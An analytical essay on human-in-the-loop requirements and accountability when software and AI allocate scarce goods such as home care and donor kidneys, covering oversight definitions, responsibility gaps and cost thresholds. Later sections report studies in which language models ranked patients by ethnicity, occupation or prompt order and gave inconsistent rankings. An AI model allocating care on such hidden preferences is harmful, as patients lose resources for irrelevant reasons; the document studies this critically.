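# Human-in-the-loop requirements and accountability when AI allocates scarce resources

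## Background: scarce goods, scores and human review

Allocating a scarce resource means deciding who gets how much of it, and in what order, when there is not enough for everyone who has a claim to it. A donor liver that goes to one patient on a waiting list cannot go to the next. A government that pays for home care (help with washing, meals and medicines for people who live at home) usually has money for fewer hours than its applicants need. A health insurer pays for treatment from pooled premiums and turns down some of what doctors request. Organisations in all three fields now use software for part of this work, and lawmakers and the writers of professional codes have often responded by requiring a human to check the result.

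These decisions carry ethical weight because somebody with a real claim goes without. Even a flawless system cannot change that, so it matters a great deal whether that person loses out for a good reason. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. The decision-maker may apply the criteria inconsistently, so that two people in the same condition get different answers depending on who handled the file. Or the decision-maker may consistently apply pointless criteria, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Software is good at reducing inconsistency, but it does not correct pointless criteria and applies them to everyone. Where a government has a monopoly on the good,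 a rejected applicant has nowhere else to try.

### From data to appeal

Take an invented case. A city agency has 200 home-care places for the coming year and 1,000 applicants. The decision passes through six steps.

1. Data: an assessor visits each applicant and fills in a form with the person's age, diagnoses and recent falls, and whether they can wash and cook unaided. The agency adds hospital records.
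2. Score: a model turns the data into a number from 0 to 100, the estimated chance in per cent that the applicant will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. That admission is the target variable, the measurable quantity that the model predicts. It is not the same thing as needing a carer.
3. Allocation rule: the agency ranks the applicants by score and provisionally gives the places to the top 200.
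4. Review: a caseworker, the reviewer, opens each file and either confirms the provisional result or overrides it, which means that she puts a different decision in its place.
5. Outcome: 200 people get a carer and 800 get a letter of refusal.
6. Appeal: an applicant who receives a refusal can ask for the reasons, correct the record and seek a fresh decision.

The threshold, the score at which the answer changes from no to yes, depends here on the number of places. If there are 200 places and the 200th applicant has a score of 62, the threshold this year is 62. With only 150 places it would almost certainly be higher, even though nobody's health would have changed. Scarcity also means that an override affects a second applicant. If the reviewer moves the applicant ranked 230th into the programme, the applicant ranked 200th loses a place, although the reviewer was not looking at that person's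 file. A radiologist who takes a second look at a scan does not have to consider a second patient in this way.

An early mistake can affect the final decision. Barocas and colleagues describe a case, reported by the journalist Colin Lecher, in which a state used software to determine which sick people could have a paid caregiver. In the form's field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. Almost anyone who met the applicant would have seen that this entry defeated the purpose of the question, but the software used only the evidence its designers had made fields for. A reviewer who sees only the form has much the same limitation.

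### Learned models and hand-written rules

Nothing in the amputee's case depends on machine learning. The city agency could replace its model with a committee's table of points, with five points for a recent fall and ten for being unable to wash alone, and every other step would stay the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise uses a definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that use AI.

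People who write a rule by hand can in principle explain why they gave each item the weight they did. But programmers can make errors when they turn the rule into code, and where the policy is vague they may settle the ambiguity themselves, which amounts to making policy without the authority to do so. Barocas and colleagues take this point from the legal scholar Danielle Citron. Debate among humans does not guarantee a clear rule either. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose study the same chapter describes, found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents when allocating housing assistance, although helping the latter looks closer to the basic purpose of the policy. The authorities may have intended this, but their deliberations rarely made the reason explicit.

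With a learned model, people choose the target variable, and the computer works out from past records which details predict it and how much weight each should get. The agency has to state what it is predicting, but no committee has debated the weights. Some models learn to copy caseworkers' past decisions, which can make old habits look like objective measurements. So the case for a human check cannot rest on machine learning alone, and a law that covered only learned models would miss much of what worries people.

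### In, on and out of the loop

People who call for a human check usually ask for a "human in the loop". In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when a person must act before each decision takes effect. At the city agency, this means no letter goes out until the reviewer has confirmed the result. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The agency's letters would then go out every Friday unless a supervisor stopped the batch. If the human is out of the loop, the letters go out unchecked, and the first official to look at a case is whoever hears the appeal.

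Jacob Kaplan-Moss, who developed his view while working with public-sector start-ups, draws a coarser distinction between assistive and automated AI. Assistive AI helps a person take in information and leaves the action to that person, while automated AI acts on the information without human oversight. He accepts assistive AI in public services and rejects automated AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reports this distinction with approval in *Ethical Applications of AI to Public Sector Problems*.

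The EDPS considers a decision automated in effect if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a habit known as automation bias, even when the organisation formally assigns the decision to a person. The agency's reviewer could confirm a thousand outputs in an afternoon, too quickly to assess them, and still meet the strict definition of a human in the loop.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". They cite a typical definition, on which the approach keeps "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. The assessor who fills in the home-care form would satisfy it. Their deeper objection is to the metaphor. In control engineering, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery, and a human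 supervisor can take a place in that loop. Decision systems do not routinely have such a return path. For example, a reviewer who confirms a refusal does not routinely learn what later happened to the applicant.

The phrase "in the loop" can also confuse people because, in everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything. "Human in the loop" may therefore suggest control when the person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that uses a human's presence to make a system look as good as possible. They ask what effect the human has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it. If no effect is evident, the label is probably humanwashing.

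The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, and it calls for surveys and fieldwork on what people in these positions actually do. Part of its complaint doesn't apply to the strict definition above, which at least specifies when the person must act, but the rest does. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) says that the effectiveness of oversight depends to a significant degree on how an organisation designs and implements it, and asks for more formal and robust processes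 where the risk to people is high.

### Judgment, calculation and a lost IBM slide

The idea that people should make some decisions themselves is about as old as the software. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, made a classic case for this in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). He thought "judgment" was the wrong word for what a computer does, because a computer that applies logic to its inputs can reach only one outcome. In the central passage, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right. He argued that people still ought not to give them such tasks, because the machine will always have reached its answer "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

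This is a claim about what ought to happen, so better machines would not refute it. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, attacked the book, Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He confirmed that a main point of the book was that there are tasks people should not program computers to do. On psychotherapy, McCarthy could not see what objection would remain if a machine cured people, and Weizenbaum answered that the treatment would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. This answer applies less obviously to home care, because an applicant wants a carer and may mind being ranked wrongly more than being ranked by a computer.

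In 1972, Weizenbaum warned that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, and that people are left with no basis for challenging it. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes this warning and shows how much Weizenbaum owed to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had complained that policy-makers calculated instead of judging. If officials can calculate without judging, putting an official at the review step does not by itself ensure that the review involves judgment.

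A blunter version of the argument circulates online as a picture of a page from an IBM training course. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore a computer must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that a Twitter user, bumblebike, first shared the image in February 2017. The same user said it came from an internal training in 1979. Willison was told that someone had found the page among their father's work documents, and bumblebike later wrote that a flood had destroyed it in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the corporate collection several times without finding it. This is weak evidence against the page's authenticity, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, but bumblebike's account is the only evidence for its date and origin.

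The slide's argument needs an unstated premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it. The slide also leaves open how to judge the city agency's arrangement, in which the computer calculates and a person signs.

### Five things called responsibility

Accountability is only one meaning of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) names causality, role-responsibility, accountability, blameworthiness and liability as notions that overlap with moral responsibility. They are easy to confuse, and the home-care case helps to distinguish them. Suppose an applicant has lost a foot, but the assessor enters "no foot problems". The applicant ranks 230th, the reviewer confirms the refusal, and a month later the applicant falls at home.

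In the weakest sense, being responsible for an outcome means helping to cause it. The assessor, the designer of the form, the model, the reviewer and the council that paid for only 200 places all contributed. Software can be responsible in this sense, as a storm can be responsible for damage.

A duty comes with a role and concerns what the person in that role should do in the future. The reviewer has a duty to check the files, and someone at the agency has a duty to keep the form fit for its purpose, even if nobody ever falls.

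Accountability in the strict sense is an obligation to justify the decision to others and to bear consequences for it. The head of the agency may owe the applicant an explanation without ever having seen her file.

A person must meet further conditions to deserve blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to act otherwise. A reviewer who saw only the form could hardly have known what was wrong. If her manager also forbade overrides, she was not free to act otherwise either.

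Legal liability is the set of consequences the law attaches to the event. The agency might have to pay compensation or decide the case again even if nobody who worked there had behaved badly.

The five can belong to different people, and some may belong to nobody. An accountability gap, which philosophers more often call a responsibility gap, exists when a decision wrongs someone and no person can fairly answer for it. A regulation that names the reviewer as the responsible human gives her a duty, and perhaps the job of explaining, but not the knowledge or freedom that would make it fair to blame her for the fall.

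## What the machine predicts and what is left to decide

One popular way to divide the work at the city agency is to let the machine predict and leave the judging to people. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) formalized this idea in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. They treat recent progress in AI as better prediction, and by "judgment" they mean the process of determining payoffs, a much narrower meaning than Weizenbaum's. In their model, somebody chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. A prediction helps her guess the state, but she still has to work out what each action would be worth in each state, which takes effort. They find that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, so better machines can make human judgment more valuable.

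Even in theory, this division does not always hold. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same economists, assigns to human judgment the decisions whose objective nobody can write as code, and shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved the result.

IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) gives a popular version of this distinction, separating fact-based from judgment-based decisions. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the more accurate tool, but a country's choice of immigration policy depends on values. The essay suggests that once people have settled the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

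Separating the prediction from the decision helps someone who has just been refused tell two complaints apart. She may think the agency got her risk wrong, or that it should not rank people by that risk at all. Hospital records can settle the first complaint but have little bearing on the second. This only works if there is a point where the prediction stops and the decision starts, which is harder to find than it looks.

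### From a probability to a yes or no

Suppose for now that the agency can pay for everyone it wants to help, and that the model gives each applicant a reliable probability p of needing care. The agency can make two mistakes. It can help someone who has no need, at a cost C_FP (a false positive), or it can miss someone who does, at a cost C_FN (a false negative). If it helps, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it refuses, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Helping is the better choice when

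(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a person in need is four times as bad as wasting a place, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, which no dataset contains. An accountant can price an unnecessary visit from a carer, but C_FN, the cost of missing someone in need, includes someone lying on the kitchen floor overnight. A person has to decide how many unnecessary visits it is worth making to prevent that, so the costs in the formula are moral inputs, although they look technical.

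An agency's choice of threshold implies how bad it considers missing someone in need relative to wasting a place, even if it never states that ratio. For a threshold t, the ratio C_FN / C_FP equals (1 − t) / t. The city agency's threshold was 62, so if officials had chosen it freely, the implied ratio would be 0.38 / 0.62, or about 0.6. That would mean they considered missing someone in need less bad than wasting a place, and I doubt many officials would endorse that view.

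The cut-off was 62 because the agency had 200 places and 62 was the 200th-highest score, not because anyone at the agency chose that number. If the two costs are the same for every applicant, the expected gain from giving an applicant a place is p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP, which rises with p. The agency therefore does best by giving the places to the 200 applicants with the highest probabilities, whatever the costs are, provided all 200 clear the threshold in the formula.

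The formula can still be used to measure how far the budget falls short. If the agency's ratio is four to one, then by its own values everyone above 20% should get a carer, but it turns away the applicants between 20% and 62%. A caseworker reviewing individual files can't reduce that shortfall.

The costs also matter again when they differ between people. Suppose C_FP is 1 for everyone. One applicant lives with her family and has a 60% probability of need, and the cost of missing her is 4. Another lives alone and has a 50% probability of need, but the cost of missing him is 6 because nobody else would notice a fall. The expected gains are 2.0 for her and 2.5 for him, so he should go first despite his lower score. Ranking by score alone treats a miss as equally bad for everyone, and somebody has to defend that assumption.

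### Two applicants and one place

The formula also assumes that help works, which is more troublesome. It treats giving a place to someone in need as preventing all the harm of missing them. This assumption hardly matters for some decisions. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast a policymaker in a drought, who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether the dance causes rain, which a weather forecast can't show. The second needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an important class of policy problems resembles the umbrella decision, and that machine learning is particularly useful for these.

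Home care can both meet a present need and change a later outcome. Help with washing is useful to someone who cannot wash alone, whatever happens next. But if the city funds care to keep people out of nursing homes, it needs to know each person's risk of entering one with and without care.

Suppose the agency has one place left. Applicant A has a 60% risk of entering a nursing home within the year, and care would lower it to 50%. Applicant B has a 40% risk, and care would lower it to 15%. If neither gets care, the expected number of nursing home entries is 1.00. The agency could fill the place in three ways.

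| Rule | Who gets the place | Expected entries | Principle of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | A | 0.90 | Priority to the worst off |
| Largest benefit first | B | 0.75 | The most good from a limited resource |
| Lottery | A or B, with equal chances | 0.825 on average | Equal chances for people with equal claims |

Doctors call the rule that favours A "sickest first", and *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* links it to the Hippocratic Oath and the intrinsic value of life. A's case is stronger than the 60% suggests, because even with a carer A would face a higher risk than B faces without one. The argument for B is that a carer would help B two and a half times as much as A. If a hundred places went to people like B instead of people like A, about fifteen more people would stay at home.

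We can put a number on this disagreement. Suppose a percentage point off A's risk counts w times as much as a point off B's, because A is worse off. Then A should go first if 10w is greater than 25, which means w is above 2.5. A good enough model could supply all four percentages in the example, but it could not supply w.

The case for a lottery starts from what the loser is owed. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) takes from the philosopher John Broome the idea that people can have claims to a good even when they end up without it, and that giving each of them a chance respects those claims. Ranking by score gives the applicant in 201st place nothing, however small the gap. The paper considers cases where the claims are known and cases where they are uncertain, and the second kind seems closer to home care, since a model's estimates of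 61% and 62% may not differ in any way that matters. Someone who thinks B's claim is plainly stronger will see the coin toss as a waste of 0.075 expected entries. (How a public body might adopt a lottery is a question about governing the rule.)

Organisations often rank by risk, and not always out of concern for the worst off. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that policymakers do this in humanitarian aid, homelessness services and early-warning systems in schools, and describes risk as a common proxy for benefit. Risk is easier to estimate than benefit. To estimate A's 60% risk, the agency needs records of similar people who had no carer. To estimate the drop to 50%, it also needs records of similar people who had one, and it must be sure that the two groups did not differ in other ways. With limited data, estimates of benefit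 can be poor. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that designers build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. An agency may therefore follow "sickest first" because it had the data to predict risk, even though nobody chose that rule on principle.

Strict priority can also do harm when places are very scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that it will inevitably create new worse-off groups, and that the size of the gap depends on how the priorities are structured. It cites Passaro's older account of homelessness in North America, which claimed that well-meant efforts to protect women and children had put single men last at every level. "Inevitably" is a strong word, but if places always run out within the top category, people in the next category get nothing year after year, and their situation can get worse while they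 wait.

### Values inside the prediction

Some value choices are made before the score exists, so people cannot settle every value question by choosing w. This complicates the division of labour described so far, in which the machine supplies a probability and people apply their values afterwards.

The best-known case is ImpactPro, a product of the American company Optum that health systems used to choose patients for a programme for people at high medical risk. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) recounts the 2019 finding by Obermeyer and co-authors that the product was meant to identify patients with the greatest healthcare needs but predicted healthcare costs. Costs were a poor stand-in for need, partly because people do not have equal access to care.

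Two hypothetical patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work, rarely sees anyone, and costs $5,000. A model that ranks patients' need by predicted cost will put the second far below the first, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. If a group of patients has poor access to care, its members will tend to look healthier than they are. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test compares predicted costs with actual costs, and these match. Whoever chose cost as the target variable in effect decided that patients who get little care need little care, though probably without realizing it.

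The city agency has the same problem in a milder form. Its model predicts emergency hospital admissions, so a man who cannot wash or dress himself but whose health is stable will accurately be given a low score.

Developers also make value judgments when they decide which errors to tolerate. Philosophers of science discuss this as inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so accepting one means judging that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

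*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on which of five donated kidneys would suit which of five patients. With the medical criteria in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never passed an unsuitable pair but missed half of the suitable ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro found 96% of the suitable pairs, but about 27% of the pairs it passed were unsuitable. Gemini's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 84% against 80%. Accuracy can't settle which model is better, because that depends on whether it is worse to send a patient for pointless tests or to overlook a kidney the patient could have had.

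If a model outputs a probability, the agency can set the cut-off for acting on it. But this doesn't give the agency control over earlier choices, such as which records are reliable enough to train on, how to handle applicants with incomplete files, and when the developer has tested the model enough to release it. The probability already reflects those choices, and someone bears the consequences of an error in any of them.

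The distinction between prediction and decision fails more completely when a score triggers the outcome without any human choice. Wang and colleagues quote the lender Upstart as claiming that it fully automates around three quarters of its loans, and the makers of Velogica, a life-insurance product, as claiming that human underwriters deal with less than 5% of applications. In such a system, somebody exercises judgment once, by setting a threshold that applies to every later applicant. Calling the score "only a prediction" makes little sense if a refusal follows automatically, and European data protection law can treat such a score as a decision in itself.

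### The objections to predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues extend these problems into a general case against "predictive optimization", which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future in order to make a decision about that person. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidate systems, and examined eight with large effects on people's lives, including ImpactPro. They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven recurring flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it falls short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise.

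Two of the flaws are already familiar from home care. First, a correct prediction may lead to a bad decision, because the intervention doesn't help or makes things worse. For example, a court may set higher bail for a defendant with a high predicted risk of reoffending, and the higher bail can make reoffending more likely. Second, the target variable may not match what the decision-maker cares about.

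Other problems concern how well prediction works. A model may be used on a population unlike the one it was trained on. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about detention before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people. No one can fully foresee how a person's life will go, either. Even in medicine, developers can overestimate their tools. Epic, a health software company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A 2021 study found that the tool's AUC was 0.63.

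Wang and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot fix unequal performance between groups by adjusting the algorithm, because a system can be statistically fair and still prolong an old inequality. People need a way to contest decisions, but providing one costs money and reduces the savings that justified the system. In 2013, the Dutch authorities deployed a fraud-detection algorithm that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse.

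Finally, people may change their behaviour to get a better score. Officials once considered allocating kidneys by a prediction of how long each patient would live after a transplant, and Wang and colleagues point out that patients who let their kidneys fail at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one. This example seems weaker to me than the rest, because patients would have to accept kidney failure to gain that advantage.

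Much of this applies to people as well. A caseworker who ranks applicants by experience is also predicting, usually without knowing how much a carer would help each of them, and nobody publishes a measure of her accuracy. Hand-written points tables can have the wrong target too. So the seven flaws don't show that an agency would do better without the model. Showing that would require comparing the alternatives, and some comparisons favour the model. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They found that the judges appeared to treat noise as signal, and that the algorithm could reduce crime while also reducing the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail.

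In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they find that the algorithm produces large benefits and pays for itself, which they call a "free lunch". But they call for more research and careful evaluation rather than concluding that governments should expand these systems.

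The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues say that prediction is valuable only when its users are clear about how it connects to the decision and which payoffs they are counting. Wang and colleagues want developers to show much the same thing before deployment. The camps differ mainly on what to assume when nobody has shown it. I think the sceptical default is right for allocating scarce goods, because the first two flaws would remain even if the predictions were perfect.

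### When a language model makes the choice

The discussion so far assumes a model that outputs a number. A large language model can instead read two people's files and name the one who should have the place, with a paragraph explaining why. Its answer combines the prediction and the value judgment, with no probability to compare with a threshold and no written values for C_FN or w. These weights still exist in some sense, but researchers have to infer them from many of the model's choices, much as an economist infers shoppers' preferences from what they buy.

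*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of nine models with data from earlier experiments on people. In one task, the models chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When they differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models diverged on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer.

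The larger differences appeared when attributes conflicted. In a set of 28 comparisons, 289 human respondents generally put age ahead of drinking, and many of the models did the reverse. People also made exceptions, and might pass over a younger patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless. This is like having a w so large in the home-care example that no benefit to B could outweigh A's claim. That is a possible but extreme moral position, and nobody had selected it.

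Each model's repeated answers also varied much less than the answers of different people. About 17% of human responses went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across the whole range of cases, but the models hardly ever did. A reviewer who sees one confident recommendation cannot tell that people are split on the case.

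A newer study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), seems to contradict this. It tested 12 models in 19 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. Models and people considered which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient B had damaged his own health, for example by smoking or drinking heavily, and patient A had not. Models and people gave almost identical ratings of B's responsibility for his behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, while most models chose to decide at random. Reasoning models picked A only 9.4% of the time, and the others 24.7%. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as much more unfair than people did.

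Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording did not explain the difference from the earlier results, because "Flip a coin" produced the same preference. They attribute the difference to the scenario, in which the two patients are medically alike and differ only in B's past conduct. So whether a language model behaves like a lottery or a strict ranking depends on the facts in the file and on the model. Llama 4 Scout, for example, gave the kidney to A almost every time and never chose at random.

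Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the divergence without endorsing either side, since there is no consensus that patients should lose out for their own behaviour. A majority view among survey respondents does not settle transplant policy either. The divergence still matters because an agency could adopt a lottery by installing one model, and drop it by switching to another, without anybody having debated lotteries.

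The stated reasons help somewhat. Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning text that models produced before answering. When a model had rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, the text usually mentioned that responsibility but gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason for disregarding it. An applicant could dispute that reasoning, which she can't do with only a score of 58, but the text may not include everything that influenced the choice.

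Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, show how much patients' social characteristics and their order in the prompt can affect a model's choice between them. They gave a GPT-5 model 30,618 pairs of invented patients, told it that both patients in each pair had identical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and required it to choose one. Compared with an even chance, being Indigenous rather than White raised a patient's probability of selection by 30.7 percentage points, and being Black rather than White raised it by 16.3 points. A high-status occupation lowered it by 19.5 points, and friendship with a hospital leader lowered it by 19.4 points. The model also chose the patient listed first in the prompt 76.6% of the time.

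The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100, and in 95.1% of cases the patient it had selected had the higher score. A reviewer who saw only the scores might take them for a measure of need, although the two patients in every pair had the same need. Some people would defend extra priority for disadvantaged groups, and a public body could propose that openly, but here the preference appeared in the output without anyone proposing it. The study has no human comparison and covers one model on one day without the option of a random choice, so it provides little evidence about how other systems would behave. Gandhi and Balas reached the model through an alias ending in "latest", which a vendor can point at a newer version. If an agency did the same, a software update could change its allocation rule.

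Murray and colleagues used real records from the American kidney waiting list. When they asked the three models to choose one of 15 patients without seeing the medical data, GPT-4o and Claude chose women disproportionately often, and Gemini chose men disproportionately often. The gender patterns mostly held when the models ranked all 15 patients, but a pattern for ethnicity did not. Without the medical data, Gemini picked Black patients less often as its single choice but placed more of them high in the full ranking. The format of the question is therefore effectively part of the allocation rule. The compatibility test described earlier counted a pair as suitable if the donor and patient had compatible blood types and were close enough in height and weight, so an ordinary program that checked those three conditions would have made no mistakes.

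Training the models on human choices seems to be only a partial remedy. Dickerson and colleagues used 3,960 decisions by 132 people to train and test four models. The best improved from 58% to 77% agreement with choices left out of its training, but a decision tree, a much older method whose rules a person can read, reached 78% on the same data. The trained models learned to flip coins, but mostly in cases where people had made a choice. They missed over 75% of the cases where people flipped a coin.

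These experiments mostly compare models with members of the public rather than with people who allocate kidneys. Two studies come closer to that comparison. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians in a university emergency department with 39,375 patients. Some models agreed moderately well with the physicians, but none agreed closely enough to work alone. They had particular trouble judging severity, which determines the order of the queue.

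Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used the records of households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. They had two models compare pairs of households, built complete rankings from the results, and then repeated the procedure. The two rankings from the same model correlated at between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. None of the rankings had much in common with the official vulnerability scores. Both models were very small because the confidential data could not leave the researchers' own computers. Larger models might well be more consistent, but a real agency would face the same confidentiality constraint.

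Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive help. For single adults, the main official score did best, with an AUC of 0.69. For families and young people, no ranking, including the official scores, did much better than chance. Eligibility and vacancies may explain part of this, but the official scoring rule apparently did not determine which families got housing in St. Louis.

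## Why a human should answer for the decision, and the case against

Suppose the city agency fixes all these problems. Its model predicts how much a carer would help each applicant, elected councillors have debated and published the weight w, and the ranking comes out the same every time. Many people would still object to a refusal that no person had decided on. At least five arguments support this objection. They rest on different premises, and only some require a person to look at every file.

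### Someone to blame

The simplest argument concerns the victim of a bad decision. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a competition essay, makes roughly this case:

1. Only a moral agent, a being that grasps moral reasons, can wrong anyone or deserve blame.
2. Computers are not moral agents.
3. So if a computer makes a decision that harms someone, nobody has wronged her and she has nobody to blame.
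4. Holding wrongdoers to account is too important to give up for efficiency, so computers should not make such decisions.

The first premise draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who thought that blaming people means having attitudes such as resentment towards them. It can be appropriate to resent a man who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. Alrawashdeh thinks it could never be appropriate to resent a computer unless it were conscious and felt pain and pleasure, because otherwise it could not understand why torture is wrong. On this argument, a victim loses something even if computers make better decisions than people, because she can no longer look someone in the eye and say "you have wronged me".

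Alrawashdeh applies the argument only to "original" decisions, which set a rule, and not to "derivative" ones, which carry it out. A sport's governing body makes original decisions and a referee makes derivative ones. In the essay's main example, a woman in her early twenties comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines treat young women as low-risk for heart problems, so the nurse puts her near the back of the queue, where she has a heart attack. Whoever wrote the guidelines is to blame if they were flawed, but perhaps nobody is if they were as good as guidelines can be. A computer could do the nurse's sorting, as long as its decisions trace back to a person willing to take responsibility for them.

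*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) describes the best reply, a dilemma from the philosopher Daniel Tigard. Either we can trace responsibility for the machine's action to a human, and the victim has someone to blame, or we cannot, and blame was never appropriate, so nothing is missing. The first half fits the city agency well, since identifiable people chose the target variable and the ranking, although Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can make such tracing impossible. The second half is less convincing. People do not resent a storm, but officials chose to have a machine decide who gets a carer. If nobody can answer for its decisions, the applicant can at least blame the officials for setting up such a service.

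The distinction between original and derivative decisions is harder to apply to learned models. A program that adds up a committee's points makes derivative decisions. The language models that chose between kidney patients had no instructions about how much a patient's dependents should count, so in effect they set that rule with each choice.

### Someone who bears the weight

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), sets aside errors and blame and asks what is missing when a machine gets the decision right. Her argument runs as follows:

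1. Every person has a claim to "recognition respect", the respect people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision may change the course of someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the judgment about that particular person, aware of what it will mean for them.
3. A machine cannot do this, and an official who merely reports the machine's output has not done it either.
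4. So leaving a high-stakes decision to a machine fails to respect the person, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Susienka focuses mainly on roles that carry duties to particular people, such as doctor and judge. One of her examples is a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment. She thinks the patient deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake. Machines have no self-consciousness or emotions and do not share human vulnerability. She considers the objection that an unbiased algorithm would treat everyone as moral equals by treating them all the same, and answers that being treated equally is not the same as being seen.

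She also complains that a statistical model judges "people like me" instead of me, but this part of her argument is weaker. She writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". If that were true, it would be pointless to take an umbrella on a day with an 80% chance of rain. A caseworker who has seen forty applicants fall at home also judges the forty-first partly by their resemblance to the others.

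A stronger reply compares the machine with the human decision that applicants would actually get. If the agency's caseworker spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 files, she would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. At three minutes each, she could finish in 50 hours, but it is doubtful that she would bear the moral weight of the decisions. Applicants would get a refusal from an official who had never met them and could not remember them. Even if she thought carefully about overriding the machine, she would give no such attention to the applicant who lost a place as a result.

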